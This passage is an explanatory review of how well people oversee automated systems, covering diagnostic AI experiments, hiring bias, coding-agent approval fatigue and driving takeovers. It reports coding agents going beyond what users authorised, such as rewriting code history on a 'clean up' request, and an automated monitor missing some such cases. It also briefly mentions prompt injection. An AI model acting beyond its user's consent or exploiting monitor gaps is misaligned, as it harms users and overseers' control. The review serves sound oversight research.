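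The physicians also judged whether the sources supported the model's answer. When they were initially right and the model was wrong, they kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases if they saw no support in the sources, but in only 8 of 23 if they did. These numbers are small, and the researchers did not randomly vary the support. Some wrong answers may have been more convincing, making physicians more likely both to see support in the sources and to change their minds. Still, a real source that seems to support a wrong answer is hard to dismiss, and checking it properly takes time.

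### Explanations and pauses that help

Explanations have improved decisions in some experiments. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to work alone or with one of three kinds of GPT-4 output. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 patients. Those who saw step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those who worked alone. Accuracy was 5 points higher with a diagnosis that had little or no explanation and 2.5 points higher with a list of five possible diagnoses, but neither difference was statistically significant.

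Step-by-step reasoning mainly made radiologists more willing to accept the model's good advice. It evidently didn't help them reject bad advice, although the researchers conclude that it helps doctors identify the model's errors. When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, radiologists followed the model in 30.4% of cases with step-by-step reasoning and 30.6% with the standard output. With the list of five diagnoses, they followed the leading diagnosis in 80% of such cases.

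Part of the advantage also came from better advice, because GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and 75% when it didn't. The benefit remained significant after adjusting for this difference, but not when the researchers kept only the cases in which all three formats were equally right or wrong. The model alone still outperformed every group of radiologists.

The clearest example of explanations helping people both accept correct AI answers and fix wrong ones comes from outside medicine. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave 80 people logic questions from the American law school admission test, along with answers from an AI that was right 60% of the time. With a language model's explanation, people accepted 89.2% of the correct answers and corrected 47.5% of the wrong ones. With the answer alone,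 they accepted 62.5% and corrected 27.5%. The explanations raised participants' accuracy from 48.5% to 72.5%, above the AI's 60%.

On visual puzzles, the same researchers found no such benefit. In one study, 27 people solved 37% of the puzzles alone, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer and 48.8% after also seeing an explanation. The explanation made them more confident but not more accurate. This is probably because readers can check a verbal argument line by line, but find a description of a visual pattern easier to believe than to check. This might also explain why members of the public did badly with written accounts of moles.

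Even the successful logic group would make a good AI's results worse. If they reviewed a system with a 5% error rate and overturned correct and incorrect answers at the same rates as before, the final error rate would be about 13%, because they overturned more than a tenth of the correct answers. People who knew that the AI was so reliable would probably overturn fewer.

Cohen and colleagues also calculated how accurate routing would have been on the puzzles. Using the AI's answer whenever the AI gave one option a clearly higher probability, and the person's answer otherwise, would have given 69.5% accuracy. People who saw the same probabilities and made every decision themselves scored 60.5%. This suggests that showing people the AI's confidence may be less useful than acting on it, but the calculation was made after the experiment and needs to be tested in a new one.

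Another approach is to make people think before they accept the advice. Xu and colleagues asked some participants to commit to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's. Final accuracy was about the same in either order, but when participants saw the AI's diagnosis first, more of them tended to be right only when the AI was right. This pattern also appeared among physicians who read written explanations. The researchers recommend letting the clinician decide first. Spitzer and colleagues, however, cite research in which early suggestions improved diagnoses and late ones hardly helped. The better order probably depends on whether the larger danger is a doctor who never thinks of the right disease or an AI that suggests the wrong one.

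Warning users about particular cases may work better than asking them to be careful in general. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 physicians trained in AI six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained serious planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw the model's general accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a numerical rating with a traffic light. Each rating was the average of three other language models' assessments. The physicians who saw this information scored 7.6 points higher than those who did not (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

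This is direct evidence that an interface can reduce the harm from bad advice. The trial can't separate the effects of the two signals, because physicians saw either both or neither. The traffic light also depends on the other models detecting the error. If they make the same mistake as the first model, a green light could make physicians even less likely to question it.

Satisfaction with an explanation is a poor substitute for results like these. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 118 people rated counterfactual explanations above two alternatives for understanding, trust and satisfaction. Most had no medical expertise, and their ratings don't show that they made better decisions. In another study in the same review, 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans with 82.5% accuracy alone, 87.7% with an AI prediction and 88.5%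 with an added heat map. The further gain from the heat map was not statistically significant.

### Whether overseers prevent discrimination

Doctors and patients usually agree on what a correct diagnosis would be, but in hiring and lending the human overseer may share the AI's prejudices. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, tested this for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany.

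The researchers first had 528 people act as applicants. Adding up numbers for five minutes measured their work, and deciding how much borrowed money to return measured their reliability as debtors. The professionals then chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, and their pay depended on how one of their choices had performed. One group had no AI. Another had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality. The third had a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men strongly and Germans less so. The researchers told this third group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate.

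The professionals followed the fair AI and the generic AI at the same low rate. Even when the AI rated one applicant two grades above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Without AI, they had favoured women and Germans. The fair AI removed the advantage for women but did not reduce the bias by nationality. With the generic AI, they discriminated against women and Italians.

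Gaudeul and colleagues describe this as algorithm aversion, because people often overruled the AI to suit their own preferences. But the AI still reversed the direction of gender discrimination, although people mostly ignored it. The experiment did not test the generic AI deciding alone, but given how strongly it favoured men, its own decisions would probably have been worse for women. The overseers therefore seem to have weakened the discrimination without preventing it. EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission's own summary, concludes that human oversight alone is insufficient and may perpetuate discrimination.

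Interviews with 13 of the participants suggest why. They saw themselves as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines, even when these conflicted with their own view of fairness. They also wanted to know when they should override the AI and whether their past decisions had turned out well. An employer that wants staff to resist a biased AI therefore has to tell them so explicitly and then check the pattern of their overrides.

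### False comfort

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, examined 41 policies that called for human oversight and argued that people are generally unable to provide the oversight these policies require. If so, the policies make it acceptable for a government to use a faulty algorithm, because somebody is supposedly checking it, and they shift the blame for its mistakes to front-line staff. Green would require an agency, before it adopts an algorithm, to justify using one at all and to show evidence that the proposed oversight works.

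The experiments support much of this argument. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that overseers be able to interpret and override a system's outputs and stay aware of automation bias, but it sets no minimum share of mistakes they must catch. The physicians in the 2025 trial were arguably better prepared than most overseers, yet planted errors still lowered their scores. The evidence also suggests that people can be useful overseers. They beat the AI's accuracy on birds and logic questions, and the hospital's reviewer could be valuable with an AI that is wrong 20% of the time.

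Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, accept that oversight often fails but argue that better support could improve it. They also think that overseeing an automated system makes people worse at it, because the more the system does, the less practice they get. Operators are therefore least prepared when they are most needed. The paper proposes that developers build in pauses at important decisions and help users keep track of what the system is doing. It also proposes that organisations train overseers to recognise fatigue, rotate them between tasks and give them enough independent work to keep their skills.

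The evidence for these remedies is uneven. Qazi and colleagues provide decent evidence for better interfaces. Training alone did not make physicians immune to planted errors in the 2025 trial, which had no untrained group and so can't show whether training helped somewhat. The tissue-sample experiment suggests that more time might make errors smaller, but perhaps not fewer. Formal authority to overrule the AI seems necessary but not sufficient, since the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study could overrule it at every choice. Mitchell and colleagues propose rotation and regular independent practice but did not test either on people who supervise AI agents.

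These remedies are compatible with Green's demand for evidence. That evidence should include the two rates in the review calculation. A hospital could log the tool's suggestions, what staff did instead and how each case turned out, much as one CSIRO interviewee had wanted. It could then estimate how many errors its reviewers catch and how many correct decisions they wrongly change. If the second number is larger, the hospital should change the review or limit it to uncertain cases before citing it as a safeguard.

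### From short tasks to daily work

Most of these experiments lasted an hour or two and used written cases or single images. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most randomised evidence on diagnostic support from language models comes from static text or structured tasks. A doctor in a clinic can examine the patient, ask another question, order a test or consult a colleague, any of which might expose an AI's mistake. The doctor also faces interruptions, a queue of patients and legal responsibility for the result. Some of these conditions should make oversight better than in the laboratory and others worse, so the experiments can't show whether oversight in clinics is better or worse overall.

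Errors are also more frequent in these experiments than in daily work. Researchers plant many errors so that they have enough to measure, and in both trials with planted errors, half of the recommendations could be wrong. A hospital would probably not keep using such a tool. In daily work, a nurse might see hundreds of correct outputs before a wrong one, and so have good reason to trust the tool but little practice in catching its mistakes. Short experiments can't show whether vigilance fades over months, whether staff learn the tool's typical errors, or whether they lose the skill to work without it.

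One randomised trial with real patients found less sign of automation bias than the laboratory results might suggest. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared clinical notes written by doctors with and without the chatbot's assistance. A statistical classifier could barely distinguish the two sets of notes, and the researchers found no significant differences in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. They take this as compelling evidence that the doctors did not simply adopt the chatbot's assessments. This is reassuring about wholesale copying, but the notes could also have looked alike because the chatbot mostly suggested what the doctors would have written anyway. In that case, the trial offers little evidence of what they would do when the chatbot was wrong.

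## Surveys and usage logs: how people supervise software agents

Short experiments don't show how people supervise an AI system they use every day. Software developers are a good group to study because many now give whole tasks to coding agents, which read files, edit code and run commands. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) cites surveys by the programming website Stack Overflow in which 31% of developers used agents in 2025 and 59% in April 2026, though the later survey was smaller. Interviews and questionnaires record how developers say they supervise agents, and usage logs record some of what they do. Together they suggest that people check plans and finished work fairly carefully but pay much less attention to the individual actions in between.

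### Short runs and human checks

For *Measuring Agents in Production* (2026), Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed 20 teams and surveyed people who build agents between April and November 2025. They kept the 86 survey responses that described a system in production or in a pilot. Of the 60 respondents who reported how many steps their agent takes before a person intervenes, 68% said at most 10 and 47% said fewer than five.

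Teams often set these limits deliberately. Sixteen of the 20 interviewed teams used fixed workflows. One agent that prepares insurance approvals for clinicians always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews medical necessity, then identifies risks. It has freedom only within each stage. Another agent investigates software faults but can't change the company's live systems, so it writes a report for engineers, who decide what to do. Such limits reduce the harm that a supervisor has to catch.

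Of the 31 people who answered a question about checking outputs, 74% (about 23 systems) relied on people to judge whether outputs were correct, 52% (about 16) used a language model as a judge, and 39% (about 12) did both. Even in a random sample of this size, the 74% would have a margin of error of about 15 points either way. That figure also includes checks during development, such as experts grading test answers, so it doesn't mean that a person approves the actions of 74% of agents before they take effect.

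The interviewed teams that used a model as a judge all combined it with human review. The model scored its confidence in each output, and experts checked the low-confidence outputs and a random sample of the rest. The sample lets experts find confident mistakes that they would miss if they checked only low-confidence outputs. In the earlier routing example, 9,000 confident decisions contained 200 errors. A perfect reviewer who checked a random 5% of those decisions would find about 10 errors. Finding 10 errors prevents little harm directly, but the team could treat a jump to 20 as a warning that something had changed.

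Pan and colleagues recruited mainly through their own networks and events, and they caution against treating the results as fixed estimates of how common each practice is. Agents have become much more capable since 2025, so the step limits are probably looser now.

### Supervision before, during and after a run

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025 for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026). Twelve of the developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The developers began supervising before the agent did anything. They wrote standing instructions and listed things it must never delete, then drafted a plan with the agent and split the task into pieces small enough to test separately.

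Once the agent was running, most developers rarely watched it. The researchers suggest this was because the tasks were small and quick, so developers could inspect the result instead. Those who stepped in found it hard to correct the agent. One developer preferred to stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again.

Most of the supervision that developers described came afterwards, and its depth depended on the stakes. One developer read and approved every line of serious software, while another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes. Reviewing was laborious because developers hadn't written the code themselves, and because asking the agent to fix one thing could change others, which meant reviewing everything again. To save time, they used four rules of thumb:

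| Rule of thumb | Its appeal | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| The plan shows what the agent did | A plan is much shorter than the code | The agent may depart from the plan, or give a wrong account of its reasons |
| Code that passes its tests is correct | Test results are quick to read | Tests cover only what somebody thought to test |
| A quick look will reveal problems | Nobody has time to read everything | Small errors in plausible work are easy to miss |
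| It is reasonable to trust the agent on unfamiliar subjects | The developer lacks the knowledge to check | Mistakes are hardest to spot on exactly these subjects |

The last rule is the most worrying because it can lead to automation bias where developers have the least protection against it. One developer read every line of a feature written in a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, decided the lines "looked legit", and released it. Another gave the same task to two agents and was more confident when the results matched. Agreement is some evidence, but it is weak if both agents tend to make the same mistakes.

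Dhanorkar and colleagues see these rules as necessary adaptations to systems that produce more output than anyone can read. That seems fair for a prototype, but for a payment system it would matter how many errors each rule lets through, which interviews can't measure.

### Approval fatigue

Many coding agents also ask for permission during a run, for example before they execute a command. People who receive many such requests tend to stop paying close attention to them, which is called approval fatigue. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of this coding agent accepted 93% of its permission requests. Anthropic's later article *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97%.

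A high approval rate is weak evidence of fatigue, because attentive and inattentive users can have almost the same rate. If 5 of an agent's 1,000 requests are dangerous, a perfectly attentive user would approve 995 (99.5%), and a user who never reads them would approve all 1,000. The important difference is whether the user rejects the 5 dangerous requests.

Anthropic tested whether people reject dangerous commands from a coding agent, using 1,053 paid testers who knew they were in an evaluation but not what it measured. Partway through each tester's session, one approval request showed a clearly dangerous command that would not have run even if approved. 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check, in which a language model reviews each action, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

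The fall from 17% to 5% is consistent with approval fatigue. But testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even early on, so fatigue within the session explains only a small part of the failure. They may already have had the habit of clicking "approve", or may not have understood the commands. They also had nothing of their own to lose in the test environment, so developers may well be more careful with their own projects.

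The automated check missed 116 commands, and testers rejected only 6 of those. Adding a typical tester after the check would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. Simon Willison, an independent software developer, accepts that automated review is better than constant requests for approval but points out that 11% of dangerous actions would still get through. He worries more about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads.

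Developers who review an agent's code carefully don't always review its actions as carefully. In August and September 2026, Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without close review. Some of these approvals are harmless, such as letting the agent read an ordinary file. But a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving any trace in the finished code, so even a perfect code review would miss it.

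Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents were more likely to approve actions without close review. This may be because those who use agents most both hear of more incidents and receive more approval requests. That seems more likely than the knowledge making people careless, but the survey can't separate the two explanations. Its sample is also not representative. The researchers kept 203 of 583 submissions after removing duplicates, suspected bots and rushed answers.

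Users push back more often when a decision concerns the direction of the work. Anthropic reports that they reject 39% of the plans its agent presents for approval, compared with 3% of permission requests. Users often reject a plan just because they prefer another approach, so the gap overstates the difference in vigilance. Still, a person can judge a plan against what they wanted, which is much harder to do with one command out of hundreds.

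The effects of fatigue can also outlast a session, because a tired user may grant a permanent permission. According to Anthropic, 62% of users had either turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115, and found that scrutiny varied with trust, time pressure, the importance of the task and the consequences of the action. They advise designers not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference.

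### Monitoring or disengagement

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses logs of its coding agent to show how supervision changes with experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions the share exceeded 40%. Interruptions rose too, from 5% of turns among new users to around 9% among experienced ones. (A turn is a stretch of work that ends when the agent finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.)

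Anthropic concludes that experienced users move from approving each step to monitoring the agent and stepping in when needed. Their interruptions suggest that at least some of them are still watching. But switching to automatic approval would by itself cause some increase in interruptions, because users can no longer stop an action by refusing to approve it.

Experienced users may also be overseeing longer turns. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a later study of about 400,000 sessions, found that each instruction from a novice set off about 5 actions and each instruction from an expert about 12. If these figures also held for new and long-standing users, new users would interrupt once per 100 actions and experienced users once per 133. The comparison is rough because expertise in a task is different from experience with a product, but it does show that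 people can interrupt more turns without checking more of the agent's actions.

Most interruptions seem to have little to do with preventing harm. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32% of interruptions). Another 17% occurred because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user had enough help to continue alone.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that overseeing a system makes people worse at overseeing it. This suggests a more worrying explanation, that people may approve more actions automatically because they have given up on checking them. The paper also describes a possible feedback loop. Tired users quickly approve confident answers and plans that are easy to skim. If developers treat those approvals as a sign of quality and train the next model on them, it will produce more such output, and users will find its mistakes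 even harder to notice.

This loop is a hypothesis, and no study has yet measured it in a deployed agent. One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they learned when to trust search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent acts, and the user must follow a long plan as it unfolds. This difference is a good reason to expect slower adaptation, but it doesn't rule adaptation out.

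The two explanations are compatible, and the evidence partly supports both. Developers reject plans and make corrections, so they still seem to steer the work competently. They seem much worse at noticing a dangerous action in work that is otherwise going well. "Monitoring" probably overstates what some of them do, since the developers in the 2025 interviews rarely watched their agents.

Agents can also stop on their own to ask the user for input. Anthropic found that on the most complex tasks, its coding agent asks for clarification more often than people interrupt it, and more than twice as often as it does on the simplest tasks. Of all the agent's stops, 35% were to offer a choice between approaches and 11% were to get approval or confirmation before an action. This is a useful form of human fallback because it doesn't depend on the user's vigilance, but it requires the agent to recognise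 its own uncertainty. Anthropic concedes that the agent may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments.

### What one vendor's logs leave open

These logs don't measure attention. A user who watches a ten-minute run closely and sees nothing wrong leaves the same record as one who doesn't watch at all. The logs don't show outcomes either. An interruption may have saved a database or spoiled a good solution, and Anthropic says it can't observe whether people later used or discarded the code.

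New and experienced users may differ in more than their experience. The comparison covers accounts opened after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published the results on 18 February 2026, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions must have averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have been keener on automatic approval from the start. The product also required manual approval by default, so part of the change may come from people discovering the setting for automatic approval.

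It is doubtful whether the pattern extends to other work. Software is unusually easy to test, compare and restore, so a developer can often let an agent finish and check the result afterwards. A lawyer may need as much expertise to check an agent's contract as to write one. Among its business customers, Anthropic found signs of human involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but 67% on highly complex ones, where supervision is presumably more valuable. A language model classified the actions and sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so both figures are upper limits.

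Anthropic also has a commercial interest in fewer interruptions. In February it argued against requiring approval of every action, and in August it made automated review the default for many customers. Its supporting data include a comparison of sessions flagged by its safety systems, which found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those with automated review. This comparison is the closest the logs come to evidence about outcomes. But users mostly chose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

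A company could learn more by randomly assigning willing users to different approval methods and following them for months. It could also plant harmless test requests to measure attention directly. Mitchell and colleagues propose planting errors this way, and suggest that a supervisor who misses one should get a break, a different task or retraining. They acknowledge that this is a form of workplace surveillance and that an employer could misuse the results to evaluate staff. The trial's results would be easier to trust if outside researchers ran it.

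### Graduated approval

If attention is scarce, it makes sense to reserve it for actions that could do serious damage and are hard to undo. Graduated approval sets the amount of human involvement by these two criteria. A hospital that used an agent for office work might arrange it like this:

| Action | Harm if wrong | Can staff undo it? | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up free appointments | Very little | Nothing to undo | None, but the agent logs the action |
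| Move a routine appointment | Small | Yes, if they notice in time | None, but staff get a notice and a way to reverse it |
| Order supplies | Moderate | Usually, before dispatch | One review of the day's orders before the agent submits them |
| Send test results to a patient | Serious | No | A named person checks each message |

Requiring human approval only for irreversible actions could greatly reduce the number of requests. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of its business customers' agent actions were irreversible, so a reviewer would face 8 requests per 1,000 actions and might actually read them. But reversibility alone isn't enough to decide which actions need approval. A wrongly moved appointment is easy to restore, but only if somebody notices before the patient misses it. Unauthorised reading of a medical record changes nothing in the database, but the disclosure can't be undone.

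Claude Code's automated mode works similarly. According to Anthropic, the agent can read files without approval and edit those inside the project, where developers can review and restore earlier versions. Riskier actions, such as running commands or contacting outside services, go to the automated check unless the user has already allowed them with a narrow rule. When the check blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, a person has to take over.

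In an early evaluation, this check blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In most of these misses, the check correctly classified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated the user as having consented to it. For example, a request to "clean up" a proposed change doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the history of the code. The system therefore has to work out what the user meant to allow as well as how dangerous an action is.

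Users may not be the best people to set the limits on what an agent may do. Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Rules that users wrote, based on the consequences of actions, blocked less overreach than either approval of each action or automated review. People had explicitly approved most of the overreaching actions when asked. A hospital would be wise to start with cautious rules written by people who know the system, and to test whether staff reject bad requests.

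Developers seem open to this kind of arrangement. Wu and colleagues asked them what would make them give agents more autonomy, and in more than half of the responses they asked for agents with clear limits, visible actions or reversible effects. Although its testers did poorly, Anthropic still advises people to personally review high-stakes changes to live systems. That advice is defensible if the reviewer is responsible for the system and sees only a few requests a day, but the company's experiment did not test such reviewers.

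## Field records from automated driving: handing control to a person

A driver who has to take over from an automated car may have only a few seconds, while a developer can leave an agent's request for approval unanswered for an hour. CSIRO lists vehicles from Tesla, Waymo and Baidu as known uses of mode switching, but this shows only that a person could take control of them. Crash investigations and company records are better evidence of whether the person was ready to. In many of the crashes that American investigators examined, the driver had stopped watching the road.

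### Three kinds of fallback

| Kind of fallback | What happens | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Driver takeover | A person in the car takes over the steering or brakes | The person's attention, and enough time |
| Remote assistance | A worker elsewhere answers a question, and the car keeps driving itself | A connection, a free worker, and software that recognises its own doubt |
| Automatic safe stopping | The car leaves the traffic and parks without a driver's help | Software that still works, and somewhere safe to stop |

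A driver can take over only if the takeover time is short enough. This is the time from when they need to take control to when they are effectively steering or braking. In that time, they have to look up, understand the situation, choose a response and move.

At 100 km/h, a car travels 27.8 metres every second. If a driver needs 5 seconds to take over (an assumed figure, since people and situations vary), the car covers 139 metres before braking begins. Firm braking at 7 m/s² adds another 55 metres, for a total of 194 metres, so an alert would have to sound when the obstacle was about 7 seconds away. A driver who was already watching and took 2 seconds would need 111 metres to stop.

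Tesla put a small number of Cybercabs into commercial service in Austin on 3 September 2026, according to *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), a notice from the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). The cars have no permanent steering wheel or pedals, so a passenger could not take over even with plenty of warning.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an automated test car operated by Uber hit and killed a woman who was pushing her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a modified Volvo with a safety driver, who could take control at once by braking, steering or pressing a red knob. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency that investigates accidents, reconstructed the last seconds in NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*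 (2019):

| Time | Automated system | Safety driver |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 seconds before impact | Drives at about 44 mph (71 km/h) | Looks down towards her phone, which is streaming a television show |
| 5.6 seconds before | Detects the pedestrian and classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 seconds before | Switches between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other" | Still looking down |
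| 1.2 seconds before | Recognises an emergency and holds back braking for one second, without an alert | Looks up about 1 second before impact |
| 0.2 seconds before | Sounds an alert and starts to slow gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 seconds before | Disengages | Takes the steering wheel |
| 0.7 seconds after | Off | Brakes |

Whenever the classification changed, the software discarded the pedestrian's earlier positions, so it never correctly predicted that she would cross the car's path. Uber had added the one-second delay because false alarms could make the car brake violently. During that second, the system was supposed to check the hazard while the driver took control, but the driver received no signal to take over. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if it could still avoid a collision within its braking limits, not to make an unavoidable collision less severe.

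The recorded speeds and distances imply that the car was about 108 metres away when its radar first detected the pedestrian. With hard braking, it could have stopped in about 22 metres. A driver who saw her then would have had a little over 4 seconds to start braking. A person might have seen her later than the radar did because it was dark, but the NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

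The investigators named the driver's distraction as the probable cause and Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision as contributing factors. They also cited the pedestrian's decision to cross outside a crosswalk, probably while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing. Uber had reduced the crew from two people to one. It recorded its drivers on camera but rarely checked whether they were following the rules. It had also deactivated Volvo's collision warning and automatic emergency braking without fully replacing them.

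Uber's decisions are the more useful part of the case for anyone designing a fallback. The investigators describe prolonged distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, so Uber could have expected it. Yet the company removed other safeguards and relied more heavily on one person's attention. After the crash, Uber brought back the second operator, monitored drivers' attention in real time and kept Volvo's emergency braking available.

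### Tesla's controls on driver attention

Ordinary drivers have less training than Uber's operators and no employer to supervise them. Tesla's Autopilot steers within a lane and controls the car's speed, while the driver has to watch the road and take over when necessary. For NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), investigators analysed 956 reported crashes. They set aside 489, for example because data were missing or the other vehicle was at fault. The remaining 467 fell into three groups:

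- In 211, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle although an attentive driver would have had time to avoid the crash or lessen its severity.
- In 145, the car left the road in slippery conditions.
- In 111, the car left the road after the driver had unintentionally switched off the automatic steering.

Foreseeable misuse of Tesla's Autopilot appeared to play a role in at least 13 fatal crashes. NHTSA concluded that Tesla's "weak driver engagement system" was inappropriate for a product that did so much of the driving. Autopilot made drivers confident in it, and its controls did too little to keep them attentive.

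The 111 unintentional disengagements are a failure of mode switching. The switch responded to the driver, but the driver apparently didn't realise that the car had stopped steering. Engineers call this mode confusion, and CSIRO's entry doesn't list it among the drawbacks. A switch that is very easy to operate can make the confusion worse, so the system also has to make the current mode obvious.

Like other incident records, these figures leave out the successes, so they can't show how often drivers fail to take over.

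Tesla recalled the cars in December 2023 to improve the warnings and controls. According to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026), 2,007,492 of the 2,031,220 cars, or 98.8%, had received the fix by January 2026. The regulator opened an investigation in April 2024 into whether the fix works. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) cites 20 crashes of the same three kinds after the fix, along with concerns from the regulator's preliminary tests. Twenty crashes in a fleet of two million are little evidence of whether the crash rate fell. But part of the fix worked only if the owner turned it on, and the driver could easily turn it off again, which makes that part a weak safeguard against inattention.

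The regulator's more recent findings concern Full Self-Driving (FSD), a Tesla system that also obeys traffic signals and changes lanes but still needs an attentive driver. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) covers nine crashes, one fatal, in conditions such as glare. In the crashes investigators reviewed, the system did not detect that its cameras' view was impaired, or did not warn the driver until immediately before the crash. Tesla estimated that a later update might have affected three of the nine crashes. An alert can start a takeover only if the software detects the problem, so drivers have to keep watching even when no alert sounds.

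Some drivers evidently don't stay awake to take control. Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026) describes 43 videos, found by NBC News, that appear to show people asleep at the wheel of moving Teslas. Online videos are a poor guide to how common this is, and official data are also incomplete. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, note that redactions in federal records limit what the public can learn from the crashes.

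The problem extends beyond Tesla. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) examines two crashes in 2024 in which Fords hit stationary cars at over 70 mph (113 km/h), killing three people. Neither the drivers nor the cars braked or steered beforehand. Ford's system used a camera to check where the driver was looking, but a brief glance at the road reset its distraction timer, so a driver could look away repeatedly without triggering an alert. It also couldn't distinguish a driver watching the road from one looking at a phone in the same line of sight. One driver was probably using a phone and was also impaired and speeding, so better monitoring might not have prevented that crash. In both cases, though, the car in front had just swerved around the stationary vehicles, so a human driver could see them in time to react.

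The NTSB also found that no federal rule requires cars to record how their partial automation was operating, which leaves investigators with inconsistent data. This is a practical argument for black-box recorders, because without a record of the alerts, the driver's gaze and the exact moment of disengagement, investigators can't tell whether the driver or a late warning caused a failed takeover.

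### Waymo's remote assistance in a power cut

Waymo's robotaxis carry passengers without a safety driver. When a car is uncertain, it can request confirmation from a remote worker. This works well if requests are rare and arrive at different times, but on 20 December 2025 a power cut darkened traffic lights across San Francisco. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) reported that cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

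Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions successfully that day. But they occasionally requested confirmation, and so many requests arrived together that a backlog formed. Some cars waited for answers and added to the congestion.

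A small rise in demand can produce a long queue. In an invented example, 50 remote workers each take 30 seconds per request, so they can answer 100 a minute. If 60 requests arrive each minute, few cars wait long. If 150 arrive each minute, the backlog grows by 50 a minute. After 10 minutes, 500 cars are waiting, and a new request takes 5 minutes to reach a worker. Extra staff would help, but if a company hired enough workers for the worst hour of the year, most would be idle the rest of the time.

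Stanford CIS, a centre for the study of technology and law, noted that some robotaxis were also blocking others, so workers might have had to move particular cars first. This is difficult if remote assistance handles each car separately.

Waymo eventually paused the service, told its cars to pull over and park, and returned them to their depots in waves. This was a safe stop applied to a whole fleet, though the company had to start it. Waymo then began giving the cars more information about regional power cuts so that they could cross junctions with failed traffic lights more decisively. SiliconANGLE's *Waymo updates its fleet of driverless robotaxis* (2025) says the aim was to avoid overloading the remote assistance system.

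The update removes some human checks in unusual conditions, when people might want more of them. It is probably still an improvement if the cars handle dark junctions as well as Waymo reports, because a check that arrives five minutes late can do more harm than good. Philip Koopman, a specialist in autonomous technology at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should now demand proof that robotaxis can handle an earthquake. An earthquake could block roads and cut communications as well as power, so a plan that relies on remote advice might fail completely.

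### The freeway suspension

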